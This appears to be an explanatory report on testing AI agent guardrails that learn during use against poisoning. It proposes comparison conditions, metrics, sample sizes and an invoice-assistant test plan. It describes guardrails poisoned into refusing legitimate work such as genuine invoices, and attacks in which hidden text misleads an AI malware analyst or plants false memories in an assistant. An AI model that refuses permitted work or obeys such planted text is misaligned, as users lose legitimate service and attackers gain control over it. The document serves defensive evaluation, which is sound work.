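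In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to repeat abuse from Twitter users. This is the best-known case of users corrupting a deployed AI system, though Tay was not a guardrail.

More recent entries in MITRE ATLAS describe related attacks. In one, malware called Skynet, discovered in 2025, contained text meant to persuade an AI malware analyst that the file was harmless. The text failed against the models that the security company Check Point tried. It was meant to evade detection, but similar text could target the judge that decides what a learning guardrail stores. In another case, a researcher hid instructions in a shared document and got ChatGPT to store false memories that affected later conversations. This attack targeted an assistant's general memory, not a guardrail's.

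### Why small attacks may go unreported

The Gmail and VirusTotal attempts were noticed partly because they involved a sudden flood of reports or uploads. Noor and Jiang's single episode or Huang and colleagues' 18 submissions would not stand out, so a lack of reports about such small attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried them.

An operator who finds the damage may not recognise its cause, because guardrails can also become stricter without an attacker, as Anthropic's classifier and Self-Evolving Defense both did. If a customer complained that a guardrail had started refusing invoices, the operator would probably correct the rule and might never find out whether someone had caused the problem on purpose.

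Published incidents can't provide a success rate either. Bursztein reports four large attempts but not how much spam got through, and nobody outside the company knows how many smaller attempts it missed. Companies have good reasons to withhold a precise account of what worked, since it would help the next attacker and could embarrass them. Their descriptions of routine procedures are more informative. For example, they show that people confirm new threats at Sangfor, but not how often those people would approve a poisoned one.

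## What an evaluation should include

An operator can test how its guardrail would handle a poisoned update by attacking a private copy. Unlike someone investigating an incident, the tester knows which inputs are hostile and can repeat the run without them. But these tests are easy to get wrong, and researchers who defended image classifiers made many of the likely mistakes years ago.

### Mistakes from an older field

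An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. Designers tested early defences against these images on weak, fixed attacks, and stronger attacks soon broke the defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called it necessary to test any proposed defence against an adaptive attack, which it defined as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

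A learning guardrail fits this definition badly because every update changes the defence, so a thorough test of one version may not apply to later ones. The operator can still specify the update procedure completely, so the attacker in the test should know that procedure and attack it.

By 2020, nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with an adaptive test, but many of the tests were poor. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Designers had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Other attacks maximised a score only loosely related to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. AgentVigil's test of Progent has a similar flaw, since it gives no credit for text that corrupts the policy but doesn't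 change the agent's behaviour.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tuned to each defence. LLMs have since automated much of the work of rewording attacks, but a person still has to decide which component to attack and what counts as success.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, studied nine defences that adapt during use, either by altering each image or by adjusting the model to it. They compared each defence with the static model underneath and found that four of the nine made that model weaker. One of the four was AID-purifier. The static model alone classified 49.3% of attacked images correctly. Adding AID-purifier raised this to 56.0% when the images were designed to fool the static model, but lowered it to 43.8% when they were designed to fool the whole defence.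 A tester who used only the attack on the static model would have wrongly concluded that adapting helped. These defences adapt only to the image or batch they are classifying, so the study doesn't cover poisoning that persists, but its comparison with a static version applies directly to guardrails.

### List the inputs to the update step

Before running any tests, the tester should list each input that the update step reads, who can write it and how long its effect lasts. If the invoice assistant's guardrail has both a permission policy that an LLM revises during each task and a memory of rules, the list should cover the inputs to both.

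| Input | Who can write it | How long its effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | The task, or longer if the episode produces a rule |
| Invoice email | Anyone who can email the user | The task, or longer if the episode produces a rule |
| Bank records | The bank, and anyone who can write a payment reference | The task, or longer if the episode produces a rule |
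| Agent's tool calls | The agent, after reading any of the above | The task, or longer if the episode produces a rule |
| Approver's decision | The user or a colleague | The task |
| Judge's verdict | The judge, after reading the whole episode | Until someone removes the resulting rule |
| Existing rules | The LLMs that wrote and merged them | Until someone removes or rewrites them |

The middle column should include anything an attacker can influence indirectly. In Rapid Response, for example, an attacker can't assign labels but can corrupt them through the variant writer. The evaluation should also consider whether an attacker can influence the user's request. Narisetty and colleagues point out that many defences treat the request as trusted, even though a stranger can trick the user into pasting hostile text.

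### Compare four conditions

The test needs four conditions to measure different effects: no guardrail, a frozen guardrail, a guardrail that learns from clean data, and one that learns from attacked data.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No guardrail and frozen | The protection and cost of the starting rules |
| Frozen and learning on clean data | The benefit and cost of learning when nobody attacks it |
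| Learning on clean data and on attacked data | The harm the attacker does through the update step |
| Frozen and learning on attacked data | Whether the operator would have done better to switch learning off |

The test needs a condition with no guardrail, because a suite in which attacks fail even without one can't show whether a guardrail works. In Narisetty and colleagues' workspace suite, no attack succeeded against Progent, but none succeeded against the undefended agent either. In a sample case they checked, the agent had read an injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. The tasks in that suite mostly ask the agent to read and summarise, so it had little opportunity to act on an injected instruction.

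An evaluation should test the guardrail with its updates frozen, because Progent with Llama 3.3 as the policy model was much safer before it started updating. It should also include a clean-learning condition, because guardrails can become stricter without an attacker. The guardrail in that condition should still have learned from an ordinary, unrelated attack, as Noor and Jiang's did.

An evaluation should test every hostile text on both the frozen guardrail and the learning one, and run a separate search for attacks against each. Otherwise the comparison can be misleading, as it was when AID-purifier was tested with a reused attack.

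### Test all three aims, then search

The fixed texts should include at least one meant to stop updates, one meant to gain a permission or exemption, and one meant to make the guardrail refuse legitimate work. The last is easy to leave out, and Shi and colleagues did so when they tested Progent.

Testing with fixed text can find serious failures with little effort. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) first optimises attacks against an undefended model and then tries them on defended ones, a stage it calls non-adaptive. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that the strongest existing attack on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that testers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model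 dates from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the size of the gap is still a reason not to rely on existing attacks alone.

CAISI developed its attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another. A search for attack texts needs the same split, because the text that scores best out of a hundred on the development tasks will have been partly lucky. The tester should report which model wrote the texts, the score the search was meant to improve and the number of runs allowed. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether a search failed because the guardrail was strong or because the search was short.

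*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the result of the best attack on each input instead of each attack's average across inputs. This is appropriate when an attacker can tailor the text to the task. Because an LLM's behaviour varies between runs, the tester should select the best text in one set of runs and measure its success in another.

### Use the real write gate and more than one approver

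An evaluation should use the write gate that the operator will deploy. In SED's released AgentDojo test, the gate relies on benchmark labels, so a forged record of harm can't affect its decision and a legitimate action can't enter the memory by mistake. That test would have missed the judge's errors that Noor and Jiang found.

Choi and colleagues' poisoning test also differs from normal use because they suppressed the guard's standard mechanism while inserting the poison. This may have let in lessons that a deployed system would have rejected. The test is a reasonable way to measure the effects of stored poison, but an evaluation should separately measure what share of poisoning attempts get stored.

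The approver should vary too. Accepting every expansion gives a pessimistic estimate of ASR, and refusing every expansion shows how much work the guardrail can do without new permissions. People belong in the test as well, and they shouldn't know which accounts are the attacker's. Even a fairly careful person may not be enough if an attacker can keep asking. If someone wrongly approves a share q of malicious requests, and the attacker can trigger s of them, the chance of at least one approval is

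1 − (1 − q)ˢ

provided that the decisions are independent. With q = 5% and ten requests, it is 40%.

The guardrail should judge each input before it is allowed to learn from it, because otherwise a good score may show only that it has memorized the input. Choi and colleagues did this in their test of learning during use. They also never repeated a request, and they averaged results over 15 random orders of arrival on HarmBench and 8 on AgentHarm. Random orders are appropriate for measuring the benefit of learning, but an attacker can choose when to send poisoned input. A poisoning test should therefore also place the poison where it seems likely to do the most damage, such as early on, when the memory holds few other rules.

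### What to measure

ASR and the false refusal rate are a start, but neither shows where the damage falls or how long it lasts.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| ASR | Successful attacks divided by attempts, for each attacker goal |
| Near-task success | Share of legitimate tasks completed that use the attacked capability |
| Far-task success | The same share for unrelated tasks |
| Update counts | Updates made, refused and sent for approval per 100 tasks, with narrowings and expansions counted separately |
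| Effect per poisoned item | Change in ASR or task success compared with clean learning, divided by the number of items submitted |
| Persistence | Extra false refusals, or extra successful attacks, added up over later tasks |
| Cost of rollback | Time from complaint to repair, and the useful lessons lost in the repair |

An evaluation should report the attack success rate (ASR) for each goal, because some goals are more serious than others. Across one set of five goals that CAISI tested, the average ASR was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files.

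An evaluation should report results for near and far tasks separately, because an average can hide narrow damage. It should also report the number of updates, to detect attacks that stop updates without causing an immediate theft and to show how often users would be asked for approval.

The effect per item depends on how many items the attacker submits. In Noor and Jiang's main test, one item lowered near-task success by 64 percentage points. Huang and colleagues' attack on JSON text took about 18 submissions to raise refusals from almost none to 100%, an average of 5 to 6 points each. In SED, further episodes did no extra damage, so dividing the harm by ten episodes instead of one would make the same attack look ten times weaker. Testing one, three and ten items would show whether the effect levels off.

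The denominator of an attack's success rate should include items that the gate rejected. In the batch that compared repairs, Noor and Jiang got the poisoned episode into the learning process in 47 of 48 attempts, then measured its effect in the first ten successes for each version of SED. Leaving out the one failure hardly matters, but if an agent usually resists injections, leaving out failures would greatly exaggerate what an attacker could expect.

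The tester can measure how long rollback takes by giving a staff member a poisoned guardrail and a realistic complaint, such as a refused invoice, and timing the repair. Choi and colleagues note that people can read MEMBRANE's entries and delete them one at a time. That should make repair easier than with a retrained classifier, but they did not time it. The tester should also rerun old attacks after the repair, because restoring last month's version also removes the useful lessons the guardrail has learned since then.

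An evaluation should check that its scoring is reliable. Before calculating any rates, Noor and Jiang dropped two AgentDojo tasks because their scoring programs gave unstable results. Choi and colleagues rescored their stored results with an LLM from another family, and the figures for guarded models changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

### How many trials are enough

A result of no successful attacks means little without the number of trials. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed rate. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent trials, it contains every true rate p for which

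|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If no attack succeeds, p̂ = 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Trials with no success | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |

It takes about 73 trials without a successful attack to bring the upper end of the confidence interval for the attack success rate down to 5%. Even that may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. In CAISI's tests, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

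The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Noor and Jiang's 60 failed injections came from six tasks, each run ten times. If repeated runs of a task always gave the same result, there would be only six independent trials, and the upper end would be 39% instead of 6%. The correct upper end is probably between these figures, but it can't be estimated from these data because every trial had the same outcome. Running sixty different tasks once each would have given better evidence.

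Comparing two conditions usually takes more trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.85 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the 2025 Progent tests on banking, the attack success rate was 9.7% for the frozen policy and 12.5% for the updating policy under its worst attack. If those were the true rates, a test would need about 2,000 independent cases in each condition to detect the difference, but the banking suite has only 144. Detecting a larger effect, such as a fall in task success from 95% to 75%, takes about 47 tasks in each condition.

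### A test plan for the invoice assistant

The operator writes 160 invoice tasks and uses half to develop attacks. The other 80 vary in supplier, amount and layout. Some come from new suppliers, and some ask for several payments at once, because SED's poisoned rule interfered longest with requests to add several people. The operator also writes 80 unrelated tasks, such as arranging meetings.

| Stage | What the operator runs | Runs |
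|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 invoices and 80 unrelated tasks with no guardrail, a frozen policy and an updating policy | 480 |
| Fixed text | The 80 invoices with a standard injection and one text for each aim, in the same three conditions | 960 |
| Search | 1,000 runs against the frozen policy and 1,000 against the updating one, then the best text for each aim on the 80 invoices | 2,480 |
| Memory | 20 starting memories, each continued in five ways and scored on 12 tasks | 1,480 |
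| Persistence | 20 poisoned memories and 20 controls, each followed through 20 ordinary tasks | 800 |
| Total | | 6,200 |

During the first three stages, the memory stays fixed and the approver accepts every expansion, so only the policy can change. The search divides its budget among the three aims, which it scores separately: a payment to the attacker's account, a protective update that never happens, and a genuine invoice that goes unpaid.

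In the memory stage, each of the 20 memories first learns from nine ordinary episodes. The operator then makes five copies, and each copy learns from a different tenth episode. One copy gets an attack unrelated to payments, as the control, and another gets a crude payment fraud. The other three get poison: a fraud split into innocent-looking steps so that the judge will miss it, a fraud designed to produce an exemption, and a fraud modelled closely on a real invoice. Each copy then faces four invoices, four unrelated tasks and four new attempts at the crude fraud. This gives 80 trials of each kind for each of the five versions. Because the copies share their first nine episodes, differences between them are less likely to come from earlier chance events.

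SED's judge, or another gate the operator will deploy, decides what each copy stores. If the agent resists every injection, the operator reports that and also feeds the gate a recorded episode from a weaker agent. This second test shows what would happen if one injection eventually got through.

The persistence stage tests the most damaging poison by running the poisoned guardrail on ordinary tasks with learning switched on. The guardrail decides on each task before learning from it, so the same runs measure whether the damage fades or grows.

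The approver test uses people rather than runs. Twenty staff members each review 80 requests to expand the policy. Four of the requests are malicious, and the staff have no reason to know the account numbers in them. At 15 seconds a request, the test takes each person 20 minutes and produces 80 decisions on malicious requests across the group. It would also show whether people approve more carelessly towards the end. The last part of the plan is one rollback exercise.

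The operator should set the pass marks before seeing any results. One reasonable mark is no thefts in 80 trials with the most effective attack text found in the search, which would put the upper end of the confidence interval for the theft rate at 4.6%. A single theft would raise it to 6.7%. For legitimate invoices, 80 trials are enough to detect a fall in success from 95% to 80%, but often not a smaller one.

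### How the published studies compare

No published study covers the whole protocol. The table sets the main ones against five of its items.

| Study | Conditions compared | Aims tested against the update step | Search | Gate or approver | Near and far tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (Progent) | No guardrail, frozen, updating with and without attack | Stop updates, add permissions | Yes, scored on hijacked tasks | Four settings, with a simulated reviewer | Results by suite only |
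| Le and colleagues (SED) | No guardrail, frozen, learning | None | Yes, for jailbreaks | Benchmark labels in the released AgentDojo test | General harmless tasks |
| Noor and Jiang (SED) | No memory, clean learning, poisoned learning | All three, but over-restriction in most depth | No | SED's own judge | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues (MEMBRANE) | No guardrail, frozen, clean learning, poisoned learning | Add exemptions, over-restriction | No search for poison | Guard mechanism suppressed during poisoning | Averages only |
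| Huang and colleagues (Rapid Response) | Clean retraining, poisoned retraining | Add exemptions, over-restriction | No | Tested an added screening model | Yes |
| Narisetty and colleagues (Progent) | No guardrail, updating under attack | Add permissions | No | Default settings | Results by suite only |
| Ming and colleagues (Sangfor) | Before and after updates | None | No | Production pipeline with human confirmation | New and earlier threats |

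Some studies searched for attacks, but none scored the search by damage to what the guardrail learned. The studies that measured this damage used fixed attacks. Noor and Jiang's study comes closest to what is needed in its controls and its separation of near tasks from far ones. Its main weakness is that it uses few distinct tasks. Shi and colleagues varied the approver most, and an experiment with real users would naturally extend their work.

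### Guidance from NIST

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, advises researchers to try to break the defences they propose. It also recommends measuring competing qualities and plotting them against each other. One defence is clearly better than another only if it improves at least one quality without making any other worse. By this standard, Narisetty and colleagues' results for Progent on Slack are a trade-off. The attack success rate fell sharply, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 47.5% to 20.8%.

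The taxonomy is less helpful for narrow over-restriction. Vassilev and colleagues describe availability poisoning as typically degrading a model on all inputs, and treat targeted poisoning as an integrity attack. An attack that makes a guardrail refuse only questions about law, or only one supplier's invoices, fits neither description. They also say operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy and F1. Such monitoring is reasonable for an attack that disables a whole spam filter, but it could miss attacks as narrow as Huang and colleagues'.

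NIST is revising this guidance and released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on November 9, with comments open until December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index of them. Earlier in the year, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited the public to submit case studies and recommendations on securing agents, to inform CAISI's work. The draft is a taxonomy meant to inform later standards and practice guides, not a test protocol, so operators who want to test a learning guardrail now will have to assemble a protocol from the research.

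### What to test first

An evaluation like this may be too expensive. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial testing is often difficult and slow, which weakens evaluations. Guardrails add to the expense. In Narisetty and colleagues' experiments, runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many LLM calls per task as runs without it. The plan for the invoice assistant would cost $620 at 10 cents per run, which is little for a bank but more than many researchers would spend on every version of a prototype.

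Most of the value comes from the cheaper items, so an operator with a limited budget could work through them in this order:

1. List the inputs and who can write them. This takes no runs and shows which attacks are possible.
2. Poison one update through the real write gate, then compare near-task success with clean learning. Noor and Jiang's pilot had only 15 attempts at legitimate tasks after poisoning, and the agent completed four of them. A test of that size would have exposed the problem.
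3. Log every update and carry out one rollback exercise. Both add little to the cost of running the guardrail.
4. Send text for each aim to the frozen and updating versions. This can reveal whether updating does more harm than good, as it did with the weaker policy models in Progent.
5. Test real approvers, if the guardrail asks people for permission.
6. Search for better attacks, starting with the aim that would cost users most.
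7. Follow the damage through a long period of ordinary use.

Search comes late because it needs the most runs, and those runs are wasted if the guardrail already fails against fixed text. An operator who stops before search may know that the guardrail has no obvious flaw, but shouldn't advertise a low attack success rate. The order also depends on the guardrail. Persistence tests can be skipped for a policy that expires with each task, but should come earlier for a classifier whose training data carries over between versions.

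Retesting takes more work in the long run. At Sangfor's rate of about seven updates a month, repeating the whole invoice plan after each update would take more than 43,000 runs a month. Running only the 80 invoices and 80 unrelated tasks on each new version would take 1,120. The operator could reserve the full plan for changes to the update procedure itself, such as a new judge, a cheaper policy model or a different rule for approving expansions.
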